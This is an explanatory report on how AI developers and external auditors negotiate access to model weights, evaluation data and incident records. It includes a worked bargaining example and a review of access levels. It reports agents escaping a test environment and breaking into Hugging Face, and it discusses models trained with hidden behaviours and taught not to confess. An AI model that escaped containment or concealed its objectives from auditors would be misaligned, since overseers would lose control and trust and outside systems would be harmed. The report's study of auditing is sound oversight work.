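# Negotiating access to AI model internals and evaluation data between developers and external auditors

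## Who bargains over access, and what they bargain over

A handful of companies train the most advanced AI models, and they hold most of the evidence about whether those models are safe. They keep the models on their own computers, run most of the safety tests, and write the internal reports when something goes wrong. Outsiders who want to check the companies' claims need access to some of this material. Laws, public pledges and contracts rarely specify how much access a company must give, so the two sides negotiate over what the outsiders may see, for how long, and how much of it they may publish.

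The developer is the company that trains the model and controls access to it. The external auditor is any outside body that examines the model or the developer's practices, though many of these bodies call themselves evaluators or assessors. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes an unresolved "tug-of-war" in which auditors ask for more access and companies resist, citing trade secrecy and privacy.

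### The parties

OpenAI and Anthropic appear in most of the publicly known negotiations. Google DeepMind often mentions outside assessment but doesn't name the assessors, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). The large developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, has published an account of how its members use outside assessors. The Forum believes an assessor should get "only the minimum information necessary", while the developer protects its training data and the model itself.

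The external auditors are nonprofits and businesses. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do unaided and reviews developers' reports on the risks of their own systems. SecureBio is a nonprofit that specialises in biological threats. Anthropic has chosen Faculty, a business owned by the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, an auditor who works inside the developer's offices and systems for an extended period.

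Who pays an evaluator matters. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates*. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work, and the two companies already run a joint business group, as Tom's Guide reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant business with the developer it assesses, a standard Accenture appears not to meet.

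Governments take part both as testers and as regulators. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation employ technical staff who test models before release, but only by agreement with the developer. The British institute has no regulation to enforce, according to the experts who chaired the drafting of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Regulators have more leverage, because a developer that refuses them risks more than bad publicity. They include the Commission's AI Office and the US Federal Trade Commission, which by October 2026 had opened an industry-wide inquiry into AI developers.

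### Model internals, evaluation data and incident records

Model internals include the weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts, and the architecture, which is the plan of how the model's parts connect. They also include activations, the values the model computes while processing a particular input, and gradients, which measure how its output would change if the numbers used to compute it changed slightly. Training checkpoints, the copies of the model that a developer saves during training, are internals too.

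The standard terms for an auditor's level of access come from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) defines black-box access as the ability to send a system inputs and study the outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the inner workings, for example some of the activations, or the probabilities the model gave to each possible next word. White-box access is full access to the weights, activations and gradients, along with the ability to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples the auditor chooses. Grey-box access covers a wide range, and a developer can grant much of it through a special interface without handing over a copy of the weights.

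Auditors want access to a model's internals because a model can behave well in every conversation they think to try and still have something wrong with it. In an auditing game, researchers plant a flaw in a model and challenge other teams to find it. Goyal and colleagues cite one such game in which a team with the weights and the training data uncovered a hidden objective, while the team that could only query the model did not. Because the successful team had both the weights and the training data, the result does not show how much the weights contributed on their own.

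Evaluation data are the tests someone has run on a model, with their settings, transcripts and results. They fall outside the scale from black-box to white-box access, because an auditor could have a complete copy of a model and still know nothing about the tests its developer ran. Casper and colleagues therefore use a separate term, "outside-the-box" access, for documentation, code, training data and internal findings. Auditors want evaluation data so they can check whether the developer's conclusions follow from its evidence, which they sometimes do not. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 argument about the risks of AI that automates AI research, which drew on a survey of staff about their use of the model. METR found that the survey gave little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its sample size and the coarseness and framing of its questions. To raise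 such objections, an auditor needs to know how many people answered and what the company asked them.

The Frontier Model Forum notes in its report on outside assessment that re-running a developer's tests often reveals errors in how the developer ran them, or a surprising sensitivity to small changes in the prompt. Re-running them properly requires everything from the exact prompts to the scoring rules, and the Forum warns that some of this may be too sensitive to share.

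Incident records are the logs, transcripts and internal reports about an event in which an AI system did something harmful or unauthorised. In July 2026, autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI's offices. Reuters reported in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* that they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last of three visits, after they had pointed out gaps in the data. Auditors want such records to learn whether an event was an isolated failure or part of a wider problem. The developer's public account cannot settle that because the developer chose what to include.

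Some of the information auditors need is not in any existing document. When METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk in 2025, Anthropic supplied existing internal documents, and also answered METR's questions in writing and let METR interview key employees.

### Law, public commitments and contracts

The rules on access come from law, public commitments and the contract for each engagement. They differ a good deal in who wrote them and who can enforce them.

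The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", and the Code of Practice is a voluntary way to comply. Developers that sign its safety chapter promise, with some exceptions, to have independent external evaluators test their models and to give those evaluators adequate access. California's SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, a term the legislature defined narrowly around death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk. Goyal and colleagues point out that the Hugging Face break-in did not trigger that duty.

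Public commitments are nominally broader but less binding. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement covering internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Each signatory commits to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. Trump has called the accord "morally binding". But it created no new law and specifies no common auditor or single testing method, as Business Standard noted in *US AI accord*.

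A developer's own safety policy is a public commitment of the same sort, though the developer can change it. Anthropic, for instance, promised in an earlier version of its policy to seek comments from outside experts on its reports about model capabilities and safeguards.

The contract between a developer and an auditor determines what the auditor will see. It can set the scope of the work, the dates, the confidentiality terms and the developer's say over publication. One contract seen by Reuters contains language that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Such terms are ordinary commercial practice, but they mean a developer can honor the wording of a public promise of independent review and still control what the reviewer may publish.

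### The trouble with "adequate"

Under the Code of Practice, evaluation teams should have "adequate access" to the model, including activations, gradients and raw outputs "as appropriate". The Code's glossary defines "appropriate" to include best practice, the state of the art and methods more innovative than either. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) interprets best practice as black-box access with minimal information, the state of the art as grey-box access, and the more innovative methods as white-box access. If this interpretation is right, "appropriate" access can mean anything from a query interface to the full internals. The paper finds a similar ambiguity in the phrase "sufficient technical access" in AEF-1, a standard for external evaluations.

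People can honestly disagree about words like these. A developer that has made a small update to an existing model may sincerely think a query interface is adequate, and Charnock and colleagues allow that it might be. An auditor who suspects a hidden objective will disagree. Signatories of the Code must also weigh the security risks of deeper access, so a developer that holds back is not necessarily acting in bad faith. But the same wording lets a developer that wants little scrutiny offer the least access it thinks it can get away with and call that adequate, and the auditor has no text to cite in response.

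Under the Code's second draft, developers were to give external evaluators "non-restrictive" access on request. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, an industry paper in the German parliament's lobby register, objected that this went far beyond existing norms, under which developers gave selected assessors access on strict conditions. The final text replaced "non-restrictive" with "adequate".

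The drafters did specify a length of time, saying that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods. Outsiders can at least compare this figure with practice. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, collects the periods that developers and evaluators have disclosed, and the recent ones mostly fall well short of 20 business days. The UK institute had three working days with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 before its release in February 2026, and SecureBio had eight days with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that April. METR's evaluation of GPT-5 in 2025 ran for three weeks, among the longest on the list. An AI model did much of the compiling, with spot checks by miclchen, and for many models nobody has disclosed a duration.

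### From 2023 to late 2026

In the first half of 2023, a small team called ARC Evals tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude before their release. It worked under confidentiality agreements and had no right to share its findings outside the companies. It could not fine-tune GPT-4 and never had access to the version that OpenAI released. The team became METR that December, and it later asked people not to describe the work as an audit, saying these had been informal pilots or research collaborations that provided no meaningful oversight.

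Casper and colleagues wrote in 2024 that, as far as the public knew, developers had given voluntary auditors little beyond black-box access and summary documents. They also noted that Google, lobbying on the draft AI Act in 2021, had claimed there would always be better ways to verify a system than direct access to its source code. Other critics noted that year that METR seemed to have had no special access to new models since the first half of 2023, though many people assumed it had a standing arrangement with the developers. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US government's AI Safety Institute, as it was then called, access to major new models before and after release, as FedScoop reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*.

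By late 2026, auditors had much more access than before. Reuters reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* that Anthropic had given six METR employees roughly the same access as its own risk staff. ITPro reported in *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* that OpenAI had signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR. Developers still choose which auditors get access, and no common standard governs the terms.

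### What each side fears

Developers worry that an auditor's staff will carry secrets to a competitor, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters in October 2026. One of them described possible precautions, such as having the developer's employees watch embedded teams or barring an evaluator from working inside two developers at the same time. The data an auditor receives can also reveal secrets. Charnock and colleagues cite research showing that the word probabilities a model returns, a common form of grey-box access, can be enough to work out details of its size and architecture.

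Auditors answer this with their own security measures. METR (2026) restricts each researcher to transcripts from models they are authorised to use, and limits what software can run on its computers. Even so, METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key to public models and later probed its systems. It believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive, but developers are likely to consider the incident when deciding whether to share unreleased material.

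Access also takes staff time, because somebody at the company has to set it up, supervise it and answer questions. Anthropic has said that working with METR took significant scientific and engineering support. A long evaluation can also delay a release. Charnock and colleagues think that safeguards from other industries can probably contain both the security risk and the burden on staff, though they add that some of the privacy-preserving tools they discuss are not yet efficient enough to use at scale. The risk of embarrassment is harder to reduce by technical means. An auditor may find something alarming and publish it, and Anthropic and OpenAI both have very large stock market flotations in prospect. Access is so hard to negotiate because the facts a developer regards as crucial intellectual property are sometimes the same facts an auditor needs to judge a risk.

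Auditors worry first about their independence, because an evaluator that depends on a developer for access has a reason to stay on good terms with it. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so.

An auditor may also get a misleading sample. Casper and colleagues warn that a developer who knows which tests are coming can adjust a model's answers on those tests without fixing the underlying flaw. Goyal and colleagues simulated a related trick, in which the developer reports the model's response to a different input from the one the auditor sent. Access to the model's inner layers was decisive for catching it. The experiment used small classifiers, which are far simpler than the models in dispute, but the concern applies to those models too.

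Finally, when a developer reports that an outside body examined its model, readers may take this as an endorsement, however little the body saw. METR had this risk in mind when it disowned the word "audit". Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, faced the same problem before the release of Claude Opus 4.6. It first received a version of the model less than two weeks before launch, decided the experiments it needed would take too long to develop, and declined to give any formal assessment.

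## Positional and interest-based bargaining

Apollo withdrew from the Opus 4.6 assessment. Developers and auditors who keep negotiating have to decide what to insist on, what to trade, and when a poor deal is worse than none. Much of the vocabulary for these decisions comes from Fisher and Ury's *Getting to Yes*, a negotiation handbook first published in 1981.

### Positions and interests

A position is the specific term a party demands, and an interest is the party's reason for demanding it. An auditor who says "we need the weights" is stating a position, and the interest behind it may be to find out whether the model has a hidden objective. A developer who replies that the weights can't leave its premises is also stating a position, probably because it fears theft. These positions conflict, but the interests may be compatible, since the auditor could run its tests on the developer's own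 computers.

In positional bargaining, each side opens with a demand and then makes concessions, usually slowly. Fisher and Ury describe a hard version, in which negotiators cling to their positions, make threats and mislead the other side about the least they would accept. In the soft version, negotiators concede to stay on good terms. Fisher and Ury instead recommend "principled" negotiation, which other writers call interest-based bargaining.

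*Cooperative or Interest-Based Negotiation* (Folberg, Golann and colleagues, 2010) gives five pieces of advice for interest-based bargaining. Negotiators should keep the people separate from the problem, so that a disagreement about data doesn't become a quarrel about someone's honesty. They should ask why the other side wants what it wants, in order to understand its reasons rather than make it defend itself. They should look for options that benefit both sides, settle what remains by objective criteria, and know what they will do if the talks fail.

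The standard example of an option that benefits both sides is the Sinai settlement between Egypt and Israel. The two countries spent years redrawing a boundary across the Sinai, assuming that any land one side gained was a loss to the other. But Egypt cared most about sovereignty and Israel about security, so a demilitarised zone under Egyptian sovereignty gave each country what it valued most.

An objective criterion is a standard that neither side controls. Fisher and Ury give the example of an insurer that offers $13,600 for a wrecked car. The owner asks how the insurer arrived at that number instead of haggling over a rival figure. The two sides then start from the $14,800 asking price of a car of the same model and add $1,650, based on the insurer's own tables, because the owner's car had fewer miles.

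A party's no-deal alternatives are the options it has if talks fail. Fisher and Ury call the best of these the BATNA (best alternative to a negotiated agreement) and recommend judging every offer against it. A developer without a deal can release its model unreviewed and accept some criticism, or look for a more accommodating auditor. An auditor without a deal can test the public version of the model or spend its time on another company. The zone of possible agreement consists of the deals that both sides prefer to their no-deal alternatives. If there are no such deals, the talks should fail, however skilled the negotiators are.

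### A worked example

Suppose an auditor and a developer are negotiating over three issues: how much access the auditor gets, who controls publication, and whether the developer can bar members of the audit team from working for its rivals. The auditor could get black-box access only, access to the developer's unreleased internal model with its raw chain of thought (the unedited text in which a model reasons before it answers or acts), or employee-level access, which is roughly what the developer's own risk staff have.

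Each side scores every outcome in points, and its score for a whole deal is the sum of its scores on the three issues. The numbers are invented.

| Issue | Outcome | Auditor | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth of access | Black-box | 0 | 30 |
| | Internal model with raw chain of thought | 25 | 20 |
| | Employee-level | 40 | 0 |
| Publication | Developer approves the text | 0 | 40 |
| | Auditor publishes, subject to listed redactions | 35 | 35 |
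| | Auditor publishes with no redactions | 40 | 0 |
| Work for rivals | No bar | 20 | 0 |
| | Bar on the audit team | 15 | 30 |
| No deal | | 30 | 40 |

Under "listed redactions", the two sides agree in advance on the kinds of confidential material the developer may remove, and the auditor decides everything else. Similarly, Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions from METR but, Reuters reported, cannot veto METR's findings. The developer in the example likes this option almost as much as a veto because it mainly worries about leaking a few specific secrets. The auditor seldom wants to publish those secrets, so it likes the option almost as much as complete freedom.

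If each side opens by asking for its favourite outcome on every issue, each offer leaves the other side worse off than no deal would. The auditor's offer is worth 100 points to the auditor and 0 to the developer. The developer's offer is worth 100 points to the developer and 15 to the auditor, which would get 30 with no deal.

Negotiators often try to break a deadlock by letting each side win some of the issues. Here the auditor gets employee-level access and its way on working for rivals, while the developer gets approval of the text. This gives the auditor 60 points and the developer 40. The developer would also have 40 points with no deal, so it has no reason to sign, even though each side won something.

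Both sides can do better than the issue-by-issue trade by considering all three issues together. With a bar, the auditor loses only 5 points and the developer gains 30. If listed redactions replace developer approval, the developer loses 5 and the auditor gains 35. If they make both changes and settle on the internal model with raw chain of thought, the auditor gets 75 points and the developer 85.

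Of the 18 possible packages, ten leave both sides better off than no deal. For seven of those ten, there is another package that both sides would prefer. The table compares the remaining three with the issue-by-issue trade.

| Package | Auditor | Developer | Gains over no deal | Product of gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee-level, developer approval, no bar | 60 | 40 | 30 and 0 | 0 |
| Black-box, listed redactions, bar | 50 | 95 | 20 and 55 | 1,100 |
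| Raw chain of thought, listed redactions, bar | 75 | 85 | 45 and 45 | 2,025 |
| Employee-level, listed redactions, bar | 90 | 65 | 60 and 25 | 1,500 |

All three surviving packages include listed redactions and a bar, and differ only in depth. Considering both sides' interests has settled the first two issues, but any change in depth that helps one side hurts the other.

### Nash's solution

The last column of the table gives one way to choose among the remaining packages. In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) asked what deal two rational parties should expect to reach, and set out some conditions that a reasonable answer should meet. The parties should not accept a deal if another would be better for both. If they would choose a certain deal from a long list, they should choose the same one from a shorter list that still contains it. If their situations are symmetrical, they should gain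 equally. Nash proved that the only rule that meets all of these conditions is to choose the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over no deal. In the example, this is the package with raw chain of thought, for which the product is (75 − 30) × (85 − 40) = 45 × 45 = 2,025.

The proof starts by rescaling the points so that the deal with the highest product gives each side a gain of exactly 1, which here means dividing all gains by 45. No other deal can then give gains totaling more than 2. If one did, a lottery between that deal and the first could have a product above 1, which is already the maximum. The employee-level package, for instance, gives 1.33 and 0.56, a total of 1.89. So all the available deals fit inside a symmetrical square with the point (1, 1) in the middle of one edge. If every deal in the square were available, the parties would choose (1, 1), because it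 is the only point that treats them equally and leaves no way for both to gain more. Removing the deals that aren't really available doesn't remove (1, 1), so the parties still choose it.

The units don't affect the result, because doubling all the auditor's points would double every product and leave the ranking the same. The equal gains of 45 and 45 therefore don't show that the two sides are equally pleased. The rule doesn't generally equalise gains either. In Nash's example of two people bartering small goods, one gains 12 and the other 5 on the scales he assigns them.

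Nash assumed that the parties are highly rational, equally skilled and fully informed about each other's preferences, which are strong assumptions for access talks. He also allowed lotteries between deals. The list of 18 fixed packages omits them for simplicity, but including them would not change the answer here. His rule is best treated as a benchmark. A deal far from the one it selects suggests that one side was badly informed, negotiated less skilfully, or had some source of power that the points leave out.

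### Bargaining in the shadow of the law

A rule about access can change a deal even if nobody enforces it. *Bargaining in the Shadow of the Law* (Mnookin and Kornhauser, 1979) made this argument about divorce. Probably fewer than a tenth of divorces in the United States involved a contest in court, so the law mostly influenced couples who settled privately. Each spouse knew roughly what a judge would order if they failed to agree, and neither would accept less. Legal rules therefore gave each side "bargaining chips". Couples could still agree to terms that differed from what a judge would order. For example, a father who would get two weekends a month with his children in court might get more time by offering the mother more money, and both might prefer that.

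Suppose a new law heavily penalizes releasing a model without an outside assessment, so the developer's no-deal value falls from 40 to 0. The package scores stay the same, but the developer's gain from each rises by 40 points. The product of the two parties' gains is now 45 × 85 = 3,825 for the package with raw chain of thought and 60 × 65 = 3,900 for the employee-level package. The best deal therefore moves to employee-level access, still with listed redactions and a bar. Without any litigation, the auditor's score rises from 75 to 90 and the developer's falls from 85 to 65.

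The best package changes only if the developer's no-deal value falls below 5. This threshold matters when a vague rule makes that value uncertain. Mnookin and Kornhauser point out that courts decided custody by the "best interests of the child", a standard so vague that it was hard to predict who would win. "Adequate access" is about as vague. If the developer thinks a regulator is equally likely to punish a refusal, leaving it with 0, or accept it, leaving it with 40, no deal is worth 20 on average. The package with raw chain of thought still wins, by 2,925 to 2,700. The employee-level package comes out ahead only if the developer puts the chance of punishment above seven in eight.

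The threshold is so high partly because the parties must choose one level of access for the whole engagement. If they could agree on employee-level access for part of it, with the points scaling in proportion, the best deal would start to change once the developer's no-deal value fell below 25. With that value at 0, the auditor would have employee-level access for five-eighths of the engagement. Even then, the law affects the deal by changing what the developer expects to happen if it refuses, and a vague rule with no record of enforcement barely changes that expectation.

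Mnookin and Kornhauser also say that a settlement depends partly on the costs of continuing the dispute and each side's ability to bear them. In access negotiations, this could favor either side, because a developer with a launch date has reason to settle quickly, and so does an auditor that has cleared its schedule and can't pay its staff to wait.

*The Elusive Shadow of the Law*, a study based on interviews with a small sample of recently divorced men and women, calls it "conventional wisdom" that law affects private negotiations but treats how and how much as an open question. It proposes that the effect depends on factors such as how people frame their claims, how they use lawyers and whom they turn to for information. If the same is true of negotiations over audit access, an auditor without a lawyer may gain little from a rule that clearly favors it.

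Divorce judges were supposed to protect the children whatever the parents had agreed, but in practice they mostly approved the agreement. They had little information when the parents weren't in dispute, and vague standards gave them little reason to intervene. One study that Mnookin and Kornhauser cite found that uncontested divorce hearings in Connecticut lasted four minutes on average. A regulator may be in much the same position when the developer and auditor both say the access was adequate, and the public, which bears the risk if they are wrong, takes no part in the negotiation.

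### Arguing about what a rule means

When a rule is vague, the parties spend much of the negotiation arguing about what it requires. For example, if a contract promises an auditor "adequate access to the model", the auditor may want the raw chain of thought while the developer offers a query interface.

Either side can argue from the text. The developer will say that the clause mentions the model but not its reasoning. It may also point to the drafting history, if there is one, such as the EU Code's retreat from "non-restrictive" access. The auditor will answer that access has to be adequate for something, and that the word "adequate" would be pointless if any access satisfied it. Arguments from text work best when the drafters foresaw the question, and in a field that changes this fast they often didn't.

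Arguing from purpose means asking what the access is for. If the auditor's job is to find out whether a model conceals its intentions, the model's polished answers are poor evidence and its private reasoning is better, so adequate access should include the reasoning. This is usually the auditor's best argument. But rules tend to have more than one purpose, and a developer can argue just as sincerely from the need to keep the model secure.

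Negotiators who argue from an outside standard are using what Fisher and Ury call objective criteria. In an access negotiation, these might be what other developers have given, published evaluation standards, or the Code's figure of 20 business days. James White, a law professor who reviewed *Getting to Yes* in 1984, thought that every able negotiator can produce a rationale for any position, and that most "objective criteria" are persuasive rationalisations. In AI auditing, the developers' own past decisions also make up most of current practice, so an auditor who agrees to follow the norm may find that it is three working days. One partial remedy is to agree on the standard before either side knows whom it will favour.

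The parties can also ask a neutral person to decide, such as a regulator, an arbitrator or an expert whom both trust. This takes time, the parties give up control of the outcome, and the neutral person needs access to the disputed material too. It works best for narrow questions, such as whether a certain paragraph reveals a trade secret, because a neutral reader can look at the unredacted page without publishing it. It is harder to decide whether the access as a whole was adequate, and each side may prefer a compromise to the risk of losing outright.

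### Power and the division of gains

In his review of *Getting to Yes*, part of which Folberg and colleagues reprint, White accepted that many negotiators miss chances for joint gain. His main complaint was that the book all but ignored what he thought was the hardest part of nearly every negotiation, the part "where one for me is minus one for you". It did not discuss how high to open or how fast to concede, though there is evidence that both affect the result.

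The worked example partly supports his view. After the parties have found every joint gain, they still have to agree on the depth of access, and moving from raw chain of thought to employee-level access raises the auditor's score by 15 points and lowers the developer's by 20. Their interests don't determine whether to make that move. Nash's rule does, but a party that would do better under another rule has no obvious reason to accept Nash's.

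White described a typical negotiation as starting with joint gains and moving to hard bargaining later. In a 1986 book, also excerpted by Folberg and colleagues, David Lax and James Sebenius argued that negotiators cannot separate the two, because a party that acts to create value makes it easier for the other side to claim that value. To find a package that benefits both sides, the auditor has to reveal that it hardly minds the bar on working for rivals. Once the developer knows that, it can expect the bar and offer nothing in return.

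An auditor could exploit the same issue in the other direction by refusing the bar unless it gets employee-level access. The threat is credible because the auditor would rather have no bar. The developer gets 55 points from raw chain of thought, listed redactions and no bar, but 65 if it gives in. So it gives in, and the auditor ends up with 90 points by holding back something worth 5 points to it. Lax and Sebenius give a similar example from divorce, in which a husband pretends to care strongly about custody so that he can trade it for lower alimony. If both sides behave like this, they may never find the package that suits them both.

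Negotiators who don't trust each other can limit their risk by making an exchange in stages. Mnookin and Kornhauser take an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which two people are each willing to give $1 million to the Red Cross if the other does the same. Neither trusts the other and no court will enforce their promises, so they split their donations into many small instalments and take turns paying, which means neither ever risks more than one instalment. A developer can similarly open its records in stages, waiting to see whether the auditor keeps the first batch confidential before handing over the second.

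The parties can also make a term depend on a fact that neither side knows yet. Lax and Sebenius describe a singer and a concert hall owner who couldn't agree on a fee because the singer expected a full house and the owner expected the hall to be half full. They settled on a modest fee plus a share of the ticket sales. Similarly, a developer that is sure its model is safe and an auditor that expects to find problems could agree that access will deepen automatically if the first tests find signs of deception. The developer can accept this term because it doesn't expect to have to honour it.

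Gerald Wetlaufer, a critic of both books, warned in 1996 that such bets are less of a gain than they look, because one side will turn out to be wrong and may regret signing. He thought real chances for joint gain are rarer than the textbooks suggest, and argued that where they exist, they give a negotiator reason to disclose its priorities but not the least it would accept. An auditor who follows this advice would tell the developer that it cares more about publication than about the bar, but would not mention that its funding runs out in March.

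In a reply published alongside White's review, Roger Fisher said that White was more concerned with how the world is, while he was concerned with what intelligent people ought to do. He argued that even parties who want opposite things share an interest in settling quickly and on good terms, and that hard bargaining over positions is only one way to do that. He also rejected "raw power" as a useful idea for negotiators. In his view, influence comes from things a party can work on before the talks begin, including its skill and knowledge, its relationship with the other side, the legitimacy of its interests, the quality of its proposal, and how its no-deal alternative compares with the other side's.

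Fisher seems right about process. A developer and an auditor will probably negotiate again over the next model, so a procedure for disputed redactions is worth more to both of them than winning a dispute over one paragraph. His answer on power is weaker. Several items on his list favour the developer from the start, since it has the money, knows what is in the records and can usually pick another auditor. His advice to improve one's alternatives is good, but the most effective improvements for an auditor, such as a law requiring access or an agreement among auditors to refuse the same terms, are more than one auditor can achieve before a meeting. Teachers of negotiation have not settled the argument either. *The Over-Emphasis on Integrative Negotiation Pedagogy*, a post on the dispute resolution blog Indisputably, discusses whether courses still teach too much about joint gains.

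### When a firm position makes sense

A party can use interest-based bargaining and still hold firm on some terms. Some terms lose most of their value if the party gives up any part of them, and an auditor's right to publish is probably one. If the developer can block a report, readers will discount favourable reports because they cannot tell whether unfavourable findings were withheld. The veto therefore also harms an honest developer, which wants people to believe a clean result.

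In the example, an auditor who refuses any deal with developer approval rules out six of the 18 packages, but none of the three best. Insisting on no redactions is much riskier. The auditor's best package within the zone of agreement is then raw chain of thought with a bar, which is worth 80 points to the auditor and 50 to the developer. Compared with listed redactions, the auditor gains 5 points and the developer loses 35, which leaves the developer only 10 points above its no-deal value. If the auditor slightly misjudges what the developer will tolerate, it could end up with no deal, which is worth 30 points to it.

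Precedent is another reason to be firm. An auditor who lets one developer edit its findings can expect the next to ask for the same terms, so the concession does more harm than it seems to in a single negotiation. Developers also have commitments they can't trade for gains on other issues, such as a promise to keep customers' data private.

Holding firm is dangerous when both sides publicly commit to terms that don't overlap, because each then loses face by conceding. A party can reduce that danger by holding firm on the interest and staying flexible about the wording. An auditor might announce that it will never let a developer suppress a finding about risk, and then negotiate over which technical details the developer may redact.

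## Levels of access to model internals and ways to grant them

In practice there are about ten kinds of access, not just the three levels in the worked example. A developer can grant most of them separately, so the developer and auditor have more to trade.

The argument for giving auditors more than black-box (query-only) access draws heavily on a 2024 paper by Casper and colleagues. They argued that a query can prove a flaw exists by triggering it, but that without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can prove a model has no flaws. They also feared that regulators would adopt black-box audits as the norm simply because those came first.

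### What each kind of access reveals

An auditor with only the public interface can test how the released product behaves, but it can't easily find out what the underlying model can do, because safeguards block the relevant requests and query limits may leave too few results for reliable statistics, as Charnock and colleagues point out. Any danger the auditor finds is in a product that customers can already use. The developer takes on almost no new risk, since anyone with an account could run the same tests.

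An auditor needs a version of the model without safeguards to learn what would happen if they failed. This may be a "helpful-only" model, which the developer has not trained to refuse harmful requests. The developer can also switch off the classifiers, which are separate programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs. Comparing the model with and without these protections shows how effective they are. The risk is that a dishonest auditor could misuse the unprotected model, for example to plan a cyberattack.

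The raw chain of thought helps an auditor tell whether a model failed a task because it lacked the ability or because it refused. But it doesn't fully record the computation, and Casper and colleagues note that the reasons language models give for their decisions often don't match how the models reached them. The developer also has to worry about distillation, in which someone trains a rival model on large numbers of the original's outputs. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have distilled its models through their ordinary interface.

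Access to output probabilities mostly saves auditors time. Suppose a model gives the dangerous answer to a multiple-choice question 30% of the time. An auditor who can see the probabilities gets that figure from a single query. Without them, asking the question 100 times gives an estimate with a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points. The saving is smaller for long answers, which the auditor still has to sample. Output probabilities can also expose details of the model's architecture, but Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, think legal agreements could plausibly contain that risk.

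Auditors can fine-tune a model to test whether safety training removed a dangerous ability or only suppressed it. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which training on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety measures. If an auditor can restore an ability with so few examples, so can someone who steals the model or a customer who pays the developer for fine-tuning. But the test also produces a dangerous model and a method for making others.

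Activations can provide evidence that a flaw is absent, which queries rarely do. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might tell conservative and liberal users what they want to hear. An auditor with black-box access can only try many conversations and look for pandering, but one with the activations can train a classifier to guess the user's politics from them. If no classifier can do it, the model probably isn't using that information and so can't pander based on it.

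Gradients make the search for failures more efficient. A program can use them to calculate which changes to a prompt would push the model towards a harmful answer, and the resulting prompts often contain apparent nonsense that no human tester would think of. Both activations and gradients may also help someone reconstruct parts of the model. The risk depends on exactly what is shared, because a small subset of the weights may be harmless while certain products of weights and activations could reveal far more.

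Casper and colleagues list the techniques that each form of access allows, and only copying the weights requires unrestricted white-box access. An auditor could use every other technique through a sufficiently flexible interface, without a full copy of the weights. A copy does give the auditor independence, since the developer can't watch the tests or change the model halfway through. But the copy could leak, and the weights are the developer's most valuable asset. In 2023 Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full weights ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

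Training checkpoints let an auditor look for when a behaviour appeared and see whether later training removed it. Comparing versions also helps because, as Bucknall and colleagues point out, a developer has an incentive to submit a cautious version for testing and release a more useful one. They suggest giving each version an arbitrary identification number, which would reveal nothing about how the developer made it. The checkpoints themselves could reveal more about the developer's training methods.

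Auditors can use training data to check whether a model worked something out or had seen it before. GPT-4's ability to draw a unicorn in a specialist graphics language could be less impressive than it looked, because its training data may have contained many similar drawings. Developers have reasons to keep the data private, including the cost of assembling it, the personal information in it and the possibility of copyright claims.

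Auditors can use internal documents to see what the developer has already tested, then investigate other areas. Some test transcripts contain hazardous details, for example about particular pathogens. Charnock and colleagues suggest redacting details that aren't central to the results and restricting the most dangerous reports to auditors with strong security.

### Whether deeper access gives better audits

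Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for *AuditBench*, whereas earlier auditing games used only a handful. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation. They planted each behaviour in two ways, using either example conversations or invented documents that described the behaviour. They then trained the models not to confess, using two methods, one more effective than the other. This gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

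An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any of the ten was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for every model and every set of tools.

With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without using the model's internals. This tool dropped the chat format, so that the model continued a piece of text, and used a second AI model to write many different openings. When the agent wrote the openings itself, it did no better than with chat.

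Tools that read or altered activations did worse. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained with documents and the weaker method for preventing confession, but made almost no difference on the corresponding models trained with conversations. One tool, meant to push the model towards honesty, cut the overall success rate to 22.3%.

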